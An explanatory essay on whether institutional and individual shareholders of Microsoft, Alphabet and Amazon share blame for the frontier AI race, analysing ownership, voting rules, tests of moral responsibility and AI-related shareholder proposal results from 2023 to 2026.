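# Do the Shareholders of Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon Share Blame for the Frontier AI Race?

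## Who owns Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, and what blame requires

Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Amazon are known as hyperscalers because they run cloud data centres on the largest scale. They also build or finance much of the world's most advanced AI. Most of their publicly traded shares belong to index funds, pension funds and other institutions that invest ordinary people's savings. Critics of the speed of AI development usually blame executives and laboratories. Whether shareholders deserve some of the blame depends on what their ownership allows them to do and what they knew.

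### What the companies do, and what racing means

Alphabet has its own leading laboratory, Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models. Its main rivals are OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon also train models, called MAI and Nova, but they matter more as backers of other laboratories. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and held roughly 27% of it after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. Amazon committed $8 billion to Anthropic in 2023 and 2024. Google also owns part of Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest in it. Later funding rounds have changed these stakes. Much of the money invested returns to the backers as revenue, because OpenAI and Anthropic spend it on computing power in the backers' data centres.

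The frontier AI race is a particular kind of competition, in which developers try to build the most capable AI and fear of falling behind pushes them to spend more and take less time over safety. Each might prefer that everyone slow down, but none wants to slow down alone, since a rival would take the lead and the danger would remain. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, a column for the news site Axios, quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the remedy: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." A shareholder who presses Amazon to match OpenAI's next model by the spring may well encourage such a race, while one who wants Amazon to sell more cloud storage does not.

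### The largest holders

Before each annual meeting, a US company sends its shareholders a proxy statement, which must list every holder known to have more than 5% of a class of voting shares. Alphabet (2026) lists these holders as of 6 April 2026, and Amazon (2026) as of 24 February 2026. The Microsoft figures below come from large investors' quarterly reports, which Investing.com compiles on its page *Microsoft Corporation (MSFT)*. They cover only institutions and are consistent with the 7.43 billion shares that Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026) records for 23 July 2026.

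| Company | Holder | Share of votes | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Vanguard | 9.7% | End of 2025 |
| Microsoft | BlackRock | 8.1% | Latest quarterly report |
| Microsoft | State Street | 4.1% | Latest quarterly report |
| Alphabet | Larry Page (co-founder) | 27.4% | 6 April 2026 |
| Alphabet | Sergey Brin (co-founder) | 25.3% | 6 April 2026 |
| Alphabet | Vanguard | about 3.5% | Filed February 2024 |
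| Alphabet | BlackRock | 2.5% | Filed February 2024 |
| Amazon | Jeff Bezos (founder) | 8.8% | 24 February 2026 |
| Amazon | Vanguard | 7.2% | Filed February 2024 |
| Amazon | BlackRock | 5.9% | Filed February 2024 |

Some of these figures are old because Alphabet and Amazon both rely on what the two managers filed in February 2024. Vanguard has since reorganised, and its subsidiaries now report their holdings separately. The current figures are probably similar. Vanguard held 8.95% of Microsoft at the end of 2023, according to *The Vanguard Group 13D and 13G filings for Microsoft Corporation*, and 9.66% two years later, according to MarketBeat (2026). For Amazon, Simply Wall St lists BlackRock at 6.9% and Vanguard Capital Management, one of the new Vanguard units, at 6.4%.

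Institutions hold about 75% of Microsoft, 68% of Amazon and, according to Simply Wall St's *Alphabet Ownership*, 65% of Alphabet. But they hold a minority of Alphabet's votes, because its founders, Page and Brin, own shares that carry ten votes each and together cast nearly 53% of the total.

### From saver to board

A nurse's workplace pension contributions can end up invested in Microsoft. The pension fund, known as an asset owner, holds the money for its beneficiaries and hires an asset manager, such as BlackRock, which puts it into an index fund. An index fund holds every company in a market index by a fixed rule, so the manager cannot sell a company's shares over its conduct. The manager's stewardship team, the staff who meet companies and decide on votes, votes the fund's Microsoft shares and so helps to elect the board. The board appoints the chief executive, who decides how much to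 spend on data centres and how soon to release a model. The nurse's opinions generally aren't passed along this chain unless the pension fund or the manager asks for them.

The chain is shorter for a saver who buys an index fund directly, because there is no pension trustee in between. Some asset owners also shorten it by keeping the vote for themselves. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, publishes its own ballots, and on one ballot it supported all ten Alphabet directors.

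The managers also differ in their legal power to vote. BlackRock reported sole power to vote 566 million of its 630 million Amazon shares. Vanguard reported sole power over none of its 771 million shares and shared power over only 12 million, because its funds formally keep the votes even where its staff cast them. In practice, professionals at or near the manager decide how to vote in both cases, rather than savers.

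### How the votes work

A proxy is an authority to vote someone else's shares. Few shareholders attend an annual meeting, so each receives a list of items with the board's recommendations and tells a representative how to vote. At Microsoft, an item passes with a majority of the votes cast, and abstentions have no effect (Microsoft, 2025). If people who hold shares through a broker send no instructions, their shares are not counted on any item except the choice of auditor, on which the broker may vote as it chooses. Shareholders who don't vote therefore leave more influence to those who do, including the large managers, who nearly always vote.

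Shareholders can also put proposals to a vote at the company's meeting. In the United States these are usually advisory, so the board may lawfully ignore one even if a majority supports it. Filing one takes very little stock. On 8 December 2026 Microsoft's shareholders are due to vote on a request for a report on its human rights checks, including whether customers misuse its AI and cloud services. According to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a Catholic religious order filed the proposal with 55 other shareholders. Together they hold a little over $300 million of Microsoft shares, about a hundredth of 1% of the company. The proposal won over 26% of the vote in 2025. From a result like that, directors learn that a good part of their electorate disagrees with them. Holloway (2026), in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights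 through 2027*, reports that the US securities regulator is moving to drop the federal rule behind such votes, although Microsoft will preserve the right through 2027.

Director elections have more force. Amazon's directors stand for election every year, and each needs a majority. They rarely face rival candidates, so shareholders oppose them by voting against them. Under Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, a director needs a majority of the voting power present and entitled to vote, so an abstention works like a vote against. The board expects a director who falls short to offer to resign. Investors can also use these elections to punish conduct that appears nowhere else on the ballot. For example, *Amazon Vote No on Directors (Jonathan Rubinstein)* (2026), a campaign on the website of the UN-supported investor network PRI, blamed the committee on which Rubinstein sat for omitting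 certain shareholder proposals. Shareholders worried about AI safety cannot fairly use the lack of a suitable AI proposal as an excuse, since they can vote against directors every year.

### Five tests of blame

Blame needs more than a connection to something harmful. Five questions help to decide whether an owner deserves it, and how much.

- **Contribution.** Did the owner do anything that made the race faster or less careful? Buying a share seldom does so directly, since the money goes to the previous holder and not to the company. Owners contribute more through their votes: they re-elect the directors who approve the spending, and they approve the stock plans that pay the engineers. Microsoft put one such plan to its shareholders in 2025.
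- **Control.** Could the owner have changed the company's course, alone or with others whom it could realistically have persuaded? Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street cannot command Microsoft with 22% of the votes, but a contested resolution would struggle to pass without them. At Alphabet nobody can outvote the two founders if they stay together.
- **Knowledge.** Did the owner know that the race put other people at serious risk, or would a reasonable inquiry have revealed it? A firm with a research department must inquire further than a private saver.
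- **Reasonable alternatives.** Could the owner have done something better at a cost it could fairly bear? An index fund cannot sell Amazon. Its manager can vote against an Amazon director, and doing so costs almost nothing.
- **Benefit.** Did the owner gain? The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Who owns Amazon?* (2026) valued BlackRock's Amazon stake at $197 billion in mid-May 2026. Most of any gain on it goes to BlackRock's clients, while BlackRock itself earns a fee.

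The five tests affect blame in different ways. Any blame is for an owner's contribution, which can include failing to vote if the owner had a duty to do so. Ignorance and the lack of an alternative are excuses. Blame rises and falls with the owner's degree of control. Benefit is the weakest test, because a pensioner whose fund has grown with Amazon's share price has done nothing wrong by that alone. But an owner who has profited has less standing to complain about the cost of acting.

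Almost any shareholder can object to the control test by saying that its own votes would not have changed the result. But if that excused each shareholder, it would excuse all of them, including a group that together held a majority, which seems wrong. This is why the test includes others whom the owner could realistically have persuaded. The objection still has some force, because organising hundreds of institutions is slow and the law restricts what large shareholders may do together.

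Blame concerns what an owner has already done, so an owner who has done nothing wrong can still have a duty to act. A pension trustee who took office in October 2026 bears no blame for how the fund voted in 2023, but she controls its votes now. If she knows of a serious danger and can easily do something about it, she ought to. If she hasn't acted by the next annual meeting, she will be to blame for that failure.

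The manager's responsibility also differs from the saver's. The manager chooses how to vote, employs people to study the companies and can speak to their directors. The saver supplies the money and takes most of the gain and loss, but usually has no say in the vote. Managers are paid to exercise judgement over other people's money, so it would be odd to excuse them because the money is not theirs. The manager's fault does not automatically pass to the saver, although some philosophical theories of complicity would hold savers responsible for taking part at all.

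### What owners could have known

Public warnings came early. In February 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, launched an AI version of the Bing search engine and said the race started that day. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter describing an "out-of-control race" between laboratories and calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Microsoft and Google executives also signed it.

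A stewardship team responsible for Microsoft or Alphabet could hardly have missed this. But in 2023 the team had only a forecast that respected researchers rejected, with no guidance on which vote would reduce the danger. That obliged a large manager to start asking boards questions, but it probably didn't make the manager blameworthy for re-electing them.

By 2025 these worries were no longer limited to a few individuals. The first full International AI Safety Report, commissioned by governments and written by about a hundred experts, appeared that January. The experts disagreed about how likely people were to lose control of AI, but they described how competitive pressure can lead companies to invest less in managing risks. In October a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be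 done safely. An institution could still doubt the size of the risk, but it could no longer say that nobody had explained how the race made it worse.

In late 2026, AI industry leaders issued warnings and made specific requests. On 30 November, VandeHei and Allen report, Amodei called for independent audits and for a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI asked for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Demis Hassabis, Alphabet's chief scientist, endorsed a proposed global pact to keep AI under human control, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said the same week that there was no way forward without regulation. Amodei had made a similar appeal on 12 September, and a voluntary accord at the White House followed on 29 September, but eleven weeks after the first appeal there was still no new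 law.

Some critics question the motives behind the appeals. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can afford the rules and start-ups cannot. Experts who spoke to the Associated Press for PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought that the two companies also wanted public favour and a role in writing their own safety rules. Both points may be true, but a developer can want convenient rules and still be right about the danger. Anthropic has also accepted a setback for its view by delaying the start of training on its next model by six weeks. An owner who suspects self-interest still knows about the warning and has a reason to ask the boards of all three companies for their own evidence.

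Some shareholders had clearly understood the warning. SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence*, a web page for investors, notes that even the frontier laboratories acknowledge "significant, and perhaps existential, risks to society". Yet on the day of the laboratories' appeals, the group posted the proposals it has filed at Amazon and Alphabet for 2027, which ask what return the companies earn on their AI spending.

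Many private savers have never seen a list of what their pension holds. By December 2026 they could read in any newspaper that AI might be dangerous, but to connect this with their own money they also had to know that their fund owns Amazon, that Amazon finances Anthropic and that someone else votes the shares. Their ignorance excuses a good deal, though less once they learn these facts. A large asset manager employs people whose job is to know them, so it had lost that excuse by 2025 at the latest.

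## Microsoft: votes on AI proposals from 2023 to 2026

Outside shareholders have more control over Microsoft than over Alphabet or Amazon. Each share carries one vote, and directors and executives own almost none of the shares. If institutional owners wanted to pass a proposal on AI, no founder could block it. Between 2023 and 2025, Microsoft's shareholders voted on at least eight proposals about AI and rejected them all.

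### The votes needed to pass a proposal

A shareholder proposal at Microsoft needs a majority of the votes cast, which is far fewer than half of the shares. Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2024) reports that in December 2024 shareholders cast about 4.98 billion of 7.43 billion eligible votes for or against a proposal on AI training data. Passing it would have taken 2.49 billion votes, or 33.5% of all eligible shares. The *Proxy Paper* (2024) from Glass Lewis, which advises institutions on how to vote, lists Microsoft's largest shareholders three weeks before that meeting. The top ten, from Vanguard down to UBS, held about 34% of the shares. They could have passed the proposal with little or no help from other shareholders, although some of their clients keep the right to vote their own shares.

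The proposal received 1.8 billion votes in favor. It would have passed if the holders of another 690 million shares had voted for it instead of against it. Those shares were about 9% of the company, slightly more than Vanguard's whole stake at the time.

The board could lawfully have ignored the result, but shareholders had reason to think it would not. In 2021 they passed a proposal by the investment firm Arjuna Capital about Microsoft's sexual harassment policies, and a report followed, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. Shareholders also have stronger powers than the advisory vote. Under the rules in Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025), holders of 15% of the shares can call a special meeting, and Vanguard and BlackRock together hold more than that. Even with the legal limits on joint action, a lack of votes does not excuse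 Microsoft's shareholders as a group.

### The first AI votes, in 2023 and 2024

In December 2023 Arjuna Capital and other investors asked Microsoft to report on the risks of misinformation from generative AI. The board opposed the request, which won more than 21% of the vote. The same investors tried again in 2024 with the support of Open MIC, a non-profit that organises shareholder campaigns on technology. Open MIC complained that too many companies "continue development at breakneck speeds" without strong regulation. Although this complaint was about racing, the investors still asked only for a report on misinformation.

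The next two ballots each had six outside proposals. The table gives the share of votes in favour of each, followed by the results for some of the board's own items. A dash means the item was not on the ballot.

| Item | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on the data used to train AI | 36.19% | 13.36% |
| Report on data centres in countries with human rights problems | 32.03% | 27.48% |
| Report on human rights due diligence | – | 26.34% |
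| Report on AI misinformation | 18.67% | – |
| Report on weapons development | 15.26% | – |
| Report on AI for oil and gas production | 9.71% | 8.75% |
| Audit of censorship risk in a European security programme | – | 0.79% |
| Report on censorship by generative AI | – | 0.69% |
| Assessment of investing in bitcoin | 0.55% | – |
| *Board's item:* Satya Nadella as director | 94.35% | 93.46% |
| *Board's item:* Hugh Johnston as director (lowest result) | 91.89% | 91.53% |
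| *Board's item:* executive pay | 91.34% | 91.94% |
| *Board's item:* stock plan for employees | – | 97.07% |

The most successful AI proposal came from the National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative non-profit in Virginia. It is known for opposing other investors' environmental and social campaigns, according to a profile reprinted in NLPC's *Influential Proxy Advisor Backs NLPC’s Proposal on Microsoft’s AI Risks* (2024). NLPC asked for a yearly report on the risks to Microsoft's operations and finances, and to public welfare, from "unethical or improper usage of external data" in training the company's AI. The report would also cover the steps Microsoft takes to reduce those risks and how it measures whether those steps work.

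PRI's *Report on AI Data Sourcing Accountability* reproduces NLPC's argument. NLPC cited lawsuits accusing OpenAI of collecting personal information and copyrighted articles without permission, the arrival of a former head of the National Security Agency on OpenAI's board, and Microsoft's planned Recall feature, which would take constant screenshots of what a user was doing. It called Microsoft "an early leader in the AI arms race" and, without objecting to the race itself, warned that careless handling of data put that lead and the share price at risk.

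Microsoft's board replied to every AI proposal in 2024 that the company's programmes and safeguards already dealt with the problem. On the data proposal, it added that OpenAI was a separate organisation. Glass Lewis disagreed and recommended a vote for that proposal, because more disclosure would help shareholders understand how Microsoft manages AI risks. Five asset managers announced on PRI's website that they would support it. Only the Italian firm Anima gave a reason there, and it also wanted more disclosure. Abstentions came to 217 million shares, nearly three times as many as on any other item that year.

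Glass Lewis also backed Arjuna's renewed proposal on misinformation, but support fell slightly, to under 19%. The third AI proposal of 2024 came from As You Sow, a non-profit that files many environmental proposals. It asked Microsoft to report on the risks of selling AI that helps companies find and extract oil and gas. Glass Lewis opposed the proposal, which won less than 10% of the vote.

### Six proposals in 2025

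The two human rights proposals won the most support in December 2025. Olga Bell Greenbaum D'Angelo, an individual shareholder, asked for a report on data centres in countries with serious human rights problems, above all Saudi Arabia, where the government might demand customers' data. The board answered that Microsoft had commissioned an independent human rights assessment before going ahead there. It also said it had improved its explanations each year that shareholders filed the proposal. Even a losing vote can therefore change what Microsoft publishes, though the company still built the data centre.

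In the second human rights proposal, the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, a Catholic order, asked how well Microsoft's human rights due diligence (its checks for possible abuses) prevents customers from misusing its AI and cloud services. The filers cited reports that the Israeli military had used Microsoft technology in its attacks on Palestinians in Gaza. The board replied that the checks were sound and that outside experts already reviewed them. It pointed out that Microsoft had cut off some services to Israel's defence ministry in September 2025, after finding that the ministry had broken its terms of service. GeekWire reports that Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), the other large adviser on voting, recommended the proposal, while Glass Lewis opposed it.

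As You Sow brought back its oil and gas proposal. Its backers included two former Microsoft employees, Holly and Will Alpine. As You Sow's *Microsoft AGM* (2025) argues that Microsoft presents itself as a climate leader while its AI products add to emissions. The board replied that reporting standards do not require companies to count their customers' emissions, and that the same tools also improve safety and save energy.

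The two proposals on censorship got almost no votes. A conservative investment fund asked Microsoft to report on whether its generative AI discriminates against religious or political views. The board said its existing safeguards and reports covered this. The other proposal asked for an audit of whether a programme that helps European governments defend against cyberattacks might restrict free speech, a risk the board called hypothetical. The filers' politics probably don't explain these results on their own, because a proposal from NLPC, which is also conservative, had won 36% of the vote a year earlier. Shareholders, or the advisers they follow, seem to have judged each request separately.

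### Why support for the data proposal fell

Support for NLPC's data proposal fell by nearly two thirds between 2024 and 2025, although the request was word for word the same. Microsoft reported 684 million votes for it in 2025, 1.1 billion fewer than in 2024. The difference equals about 15% of the company's shares, more than any single institution holds, so at least several institutions must have changed their minds.

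A general decline in support for such proposals explains only a little of the data proposal's 23-point drop. The proposals on data centres and on oil and gas also appeared in both years, and support for them fell by about five points and one point respectively.

The board had a better answer in 2025 because EU law had, since August, required developers of general-purpose AI to publish a summary of their training data, and a similar law was about to take effect in California. Microsoft said it would comply with both. Investors who had wanted more disclosure could reasonably decide that these laws would provide it. Microsoft also says it approached investors holding over 35% of its shares during the financial year to June 2025 to discuss its data practices and the new laws. Some of those conversations may have taken place before the 2024 vote, so it is hard to tell how many investors changed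 their minds because of them.

Proxy advice may also have mattered. Many institutions follow Glass Lewis, which recommended voting for the proposal in 2024. If it changed its recommendation in 2025, that alone could have shifted many votes.

NLPC did not think Microsoft had earned the fall in support. Its representative, Luke Perlot, said in a speech at the meeting that the company had made "minimal changes" to its AI reporting since the 36% vote. National Legal and Policy Center's *NLPC Again Presses Microsoft to Increase AI Risk Transparency* (2025) reproduces the speech. But even if the investors who switched were wrong about the new laws, their mistake was about training data, so it isn't evidence of how fast they wanted Microsoft to develop AI.

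### The 2026 ballot

The meeting on 8 December 2026 has no results yet. The Catholic order's proposal on human rights due diligence is back on the ballot as Proposal 5, and the investors behind it hold almost four times as much Microsoft stock as last year's group.

The investors accuse Microsoft of reacting too late and disclosing too little. In their statement, Investor Advocates for Social Justice point out that the company's first review of the Israeli military's use of its technology found no evidence of harm. A second review, which followed press reports, found that the military had stored mass surveillance data on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft published a summary in June 2026, but the investors say it omits the methods and most of the findings. They also cite reports that US immigration authorities increasingly rely on Microsoft's cloud.

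Proposal 5 is about what customers do with products Microsoft already sells. The company could carry out every check the investors want and still rush the training of its next model. A high vote on 8 December would press Microsoft to choose and monitor its customers more carefully, but the board would not learn from it what shareholders think about the AI race.

### Directors, pay and the stock plan

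Shareholders divided over these proposals but strongly supported Microsoft's directors, each of whom received at least 91% of the vote in 2024 and 2025. Hugh Johnston received the least support in both years, and in 2024 Glass Lewis had advised voting against him because he sat on too many boards. Nadella, who has led Microsoft's AI strategy as chief executive, received only slightly more support than Johnston.

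Investors almost certainly knew what that strategy was. In its letter before the 2025 meeting, the board said it was "particularly encouraged by Microsoft's leadership in artificial intelligence" and called AI central to the company's long-term plans.

The vote on pay also bears on the race, because shareholders approved incentives that reward Nadella for growing Microsoft quickly, with about 92% of the votes in favor. Growth and profitability targets decide 70% of his cash bonus, and his stock awards can rise if Microsoft's shares do much better than the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. These incentives are common, and they don't require a chief executive to cut corners on safety. The stock plan, which helps Microsoft compete for AI engineers, received even more support.

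In 2025, John Chevedden, a frequent filer of shareholder proposals, tried to use a director election as a protest. He had asked for an independent chair, since Nadella is both chair and chief executive. This was perhaps the request that year most relevant to control of the company's direction. Microsoft left it off the ballot. *Shareholder Setback* (Grogan-Fenn, 2025) reports that the company claimed Chevedden had filed too late, which he denied, and that it excluded the proposal without the usual wait for the US securities regulator's opinion. Chevedden urged shareholders to vote against Sandra Peterson, who chairs the governance committee. She won 96.78% of the vote, compared with 98.14% the year before.

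So very few shareholders used the director elections to object to the board's conduct. Those who voted for the directors contributed to the AI race more directly than they could have through any vote on a report, whether or not they had the race in mind.

### What AI proposals have asked for

Microsoft's ballots were typical of those at other US companies. *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* (Hong, 2025), a study for ISS, lists thirteen subjects of AI proposals from 2022 to mid-2025. They fall into three fields.

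| Field | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Environment | Emissions and climate targets; fossil fuel production; physical risks of climate change; water use |
| Society | Child safety; misuse by customers; data sourcing and use; treatment of workers; help for workers whom AI affects; misinformation; targeted advertising; weapons |
| Governance | Board oversight |

Most of the proposals were about social matters. The study defines AI proposals broadly, including any that mention AI and others at companies for which AI is central to the business. Even so, none of the thirteen subjects it lists is the pace of frontier development, the loss of human control over AI or a catastrophe. Hong does not present the list as complete, so an isolated proposal on one of these subjects might be missing. But Microsoft's shareholders did not vote on any such proposal in 2024 or 2025.

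Proposals on board oversight come closest to addressing the race. Directors with a clear duty to supervise AI could ask whether competition was shortening safety tests, although these proposals don't require them to. Proposals on weapons and child safety address serious harms, but these come from how people use a product rather than from a race to build a more capable one.

The *Proxy Memorandum* (2025) that the National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC) sent to shareholders before the vote mentions that a new research team at Microsoft hoped to develop superintelligence. NLPC used this only to argue that Microsoft could no longer blame OpenAI for the way it gathered data, and the report NLPC requested was about data. The memorandum came out within weeks of the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, so at least one active shareholder knew of Microsoft's ambition when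 many public figures were warning against it.

### Whether a vote against means consent

Investors who voted against these proposals did not necessarily support the race or agree to Microsoft's part in it. An investor who fears that AI development is too fast might oppose the data proposal because a report on copyright and privacy would not slow it. Another might think that EU law already requires enough.

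A vote in favour is just as ambiguous. NLPC told shareholders that a reputation for privacy could give Microsoft an advantage over its AI competitors. A shareholder who wanted Microsoft to beat Google whatever the risks could have voted for the proposal for that reason. The votes of 36% in 2024 and 13% in 2025 therefore don't measure support for caution or show that it fell.

Support for outside proposals ranged from under 1% to over 36%, so shareholders cannot use the excuse that they follow the board on everything. They also cannot say that opposing the board on AI is hopeless, because more than a quarter of the votes have gone against it on human rights. A proposal on the AI race could have started with a similar level of support, though some investors who care about surveillance might not have backed it.

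The lack of such a proposal is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies can exclude proposals that try to manage their business in too much detail, and the US regulator made this easier in 2025. A demand that Microsoft delay a particular model might never have reached the ballot. A request for a report on how the board weighs safety against pressure from competitors would have had a better chance, because it leaves the decision to the directors.

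Under the thresholds Glass Lewis gives, anyone who has held $2,000 of Microsoft stock for three years could file a shareholder proposal about the frontier AI race. The biggest owners can also raise the race privately with directors, whose re-election depends partly on their votes. Given what these owners knew by 2025, they are to blame if they did not raise it, whatever they thought of the proposed reports on misinformation, data and oil.

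## Alphabet: a ballot decided by the founders' shares

Alphabet's outside shareholders could not have passed an AI proposal even by voting together, because the co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes. At the annual meeting on 5 June 2026, all ten outside proposals failed, including four about AI. Outside shareholders have a better excuse at Alphabet than at Microsoft, where the large institutions could have passed an AI proposal by voting together. But Alphabet's shareholders still chose how to vote, whether to buy shares and what to say to the directors.

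### Three classes of share

Alphabet has three classes of shares, although this kind of structure is called dual-class. The table uses the share counts for 6 April 2026 in Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026).

| Class | Votes per share | Number of shares | Portion of all shares | Portion of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5,824 million | 48.1% | 41.1% |
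| B | 10 | 836 million | 6.9% | 58.9% |
| C | 0 | 5,456 million | 45.0% | 0% |

Anyone can buy Class A and Class C shares on the stock exchange. Class B shares do not trade there, though their owners can convert them into Class A at any time. Page owns 389 million Class B shares and Brin owns 359 million. Together these make up about 6% of Alphabet's shares but carry nearly 53% of the votes. The founders also own Class C shares, so their economic stake is larger than 6%. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) puts it below 20%.

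Class C shares, which carry no votes, help the founders keep control. Alphabet pays its employees in these shares, so it can issue more every year without diluting anyone's votes. In 2026 shareholders approved another 200 million Class C shares for employee pay.

The board argues that the structure protects Alphabet from short-term pressure, so the company can take on large projects such as its work on AI. But the same protection would let Page and Brin slow that work down without fear of a shareholder revolt. Few people who run a large company have that freedom. It makes the two founders more responsible for Alphabet's part in the AI race and the other shareholders less responsible.

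### The four AI proposals

NLPC, the conservative group behind the data proposal at Microsoft, asked Alphabet for almost the same report. It called Alphabet a major player in the "AI arms race" and warned that careless use of data put that position at risk. The board replied that the company tracks the sources of data for all its AI models and applications, and that website publishers can keep their content out of Google's AI training.

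Vancity Investment Management, a Canadian firm, wanted an independent assessment of what more Alphabet could do to stop its AI from spreading falsehoods. It cited lawsuits over false statements by Google's AI. It also cited a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of information, in which Gemini repeated false claims nearly 17% of the time. In reply, the board described over 350 exercises in 2025 in which a team tried to provoke harmful output from the models, and mentioned SynthID, which adds an invisible watermark to AI-generated content.

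The United Church of Canada's pension plan and other investors submitted the third proposal, which asked the board to make its audit committee formally responsible for overseeing AI, including the risks to human rights. They mentioned the "fast pace of investments" in AI and complained that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from its committees' written duties in October 2025. The board answered that all the directors oversee AI strategy and that broadly worded duties let the committees adapt as risks change.

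Inspire Investing asked how Alphabet's use of water serves its duty to maximise long-term shareholder value, particularly as it expands in AI. The board said it already publishes figures for each data centre location. Inspire was partly concerned that water shortages could delay AI development, so a shareholder who wanted Alphabet to build faster had a reason to support the proposal.

Two more proposals concerned AI less directly, one on climate goals and the electricity that data centres use, the other on data privacy. The request about the audit committee was the most relevant to the race, because it would have made particular directors answerable for AI. But it was mainly about human rights, and none of the proposals addressed whether competition was shortening Alphabet's safety tests.

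### How outside shareholders voted

Alphabet does not publish its results by share class, so support among outside shareholders has to be estimated. The usual method is to assume that every Class B share voted against a proposal and subtract those votes from the total. The vote counts below come from the Form 8-K that Alphabet filed on 11 June 2026, as reproduced in *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells securities data.

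The data proposal received 1,511 million votes. Shareholders cast 12,370 million votes on it in total, including abstentions, which count as votes against at Alphabet. The official result was therefore 12.2%. Class B shares carry 8,358 million votes, and removing them gives a very different figure:

1,511 ÷ (12,370 − 8,358) = 1,511 ÷ 4,012 ≈ 37.7%

The same calculation for the other AI proposals, and for a proposal to give every share one vote, gives these results:

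| Proposal | Votes for | Official result | Estimated outside support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on AI data use | 1,511 million | 12.2% | 37.7% |
| Assessment of AI misinformation | 1,146 million | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Audit committee oversight of AI | 461 million | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Report on water use and AI | 185 million | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Equal voting | 3,847 million | 31.1% | 95.9% |

The assumption is reasonable for the founders, who had good reason to vote with the board. But about 65 million Class B shares, with 654 million votes, belong to people who are neither directors nor executives. If none of them voted, outside support for the data proposal was about 32%. If they all voted for it, which is unlikely, support among Class A shareholders was 21%. The 37.7% figure is therefore the highest that fits the count, although *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* calls the method conservative. By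 the same reasoning, outside support for equal voting was between 80% and 96%.

The data proposal's results at Alphabet also cast doubt on whether the EU's rules on training data explain the fall in support at Microsoft. Those rules apply to Google too, so if they had been enough to satisfy investors, support should have fallen at both companies. Alphabet's official result barely moved, from 12.3% in June 2025, before the rules took effect, to 12.2% a year later. Something particular to Microsoft, such as its talks with investors or a change in the advice they received, probably mattered more.

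### Why the three-year averages mislead

AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta won 21.4% of the vote on average in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. These figures are a poor guide to what outside shareholders think, even though they seem to show that investors' interest in AI oversight is low and falling.

Founders control most of the votes at both Alphabet and Meta, which lowers average support. If every Class A vote cast at Alphabet in 2026 had been in favor of an AI proposal, the official result would have been only about 32%. Alphabet's four AI proposals averaged 6.7% officially, but their estimated support among outside shareholders averaged about 21%.

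The founders' votes also make it hard to compare companies. An Amazon proposal about data centres and emissions had the highest official vote of any AI proposal in 2026, at 18.4%. Alphabet's data proposal looks less popular at 12.2%, although its support among outside shareholders was probably higher.

But the founders had their votes in all three years, so those votes don't explain why the averages fell. They fell partly because the proposals changed. In 2026 shareholders of the three companies voted on at least ten AI proposals, more than ever before, and the new ones included the unpopular request about water. Support for the data proposal, which was also on the ballot in 2025, stayed almost the same at Alphabet and rose slightly at Meta. The much larger drop between 2024 and 2025 may reflect a real loss of support, but averages of different proposals aren't enough to tell.

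### Were outside shareholders powerless?

On 5 June the founders held about 60% of the votes cast. Even if the holders of all other voting shares had voted, the two founders would still have had a majority. Outside shareholders therefore cannot be blamed for failing to pass an AI proposal.

The founders' votes can also keep a subject off later ballots. Federal rules let a company exclude a repeat proposal if it won less than 5% the first time. The request for audit committee oversight won 3.7%, although it probably won more than 5% of outside votes.

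But powerlessness does not explain how the outsiders voted. On all four AI proposals, most of their votes were against or abstentions. They also had no chance of passing a proposal for one vote per share, yet they supported it almost unanimously. That proposal, from Mercy Investment Services and the pension plan of the investment firm NorthStar Asset Management, asked the board to phase in the change over seven years or another period that the board could justify.

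Equal voting received 3,847 million votes and the data proposal 1,511 million, so at least 2.3 billion votes came from shareholders who supported equal voting but not the data proposal. This is true however the Class B holders voted. These shareholders were willing to oppose the founders in a vote they were sure to lose, so they must have had some other reason for not supporting the data proposal. Perhaps they thought the report unnecessary, or followed advice to oppose it.

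As at Microsoft, voting against these reports did not amount to endorsing the AI race. The outside shareholders' support for equal voting rights also counts in their favour, because they were asking for control they lacked. It counts only a little, because they gave up nothing by voting for it and the same request had failed the year before.

Outside shareholders used some of their other ways to protest. John Hennessy, the board's chair, officially won 85% of the vote but only about 54% of the outside vote. Executive pay officially won 81% of the vote and about 41% of the outside vote. The outside figures are estimates that assume all Class B shares voted with the board, so they are the lowest possible.

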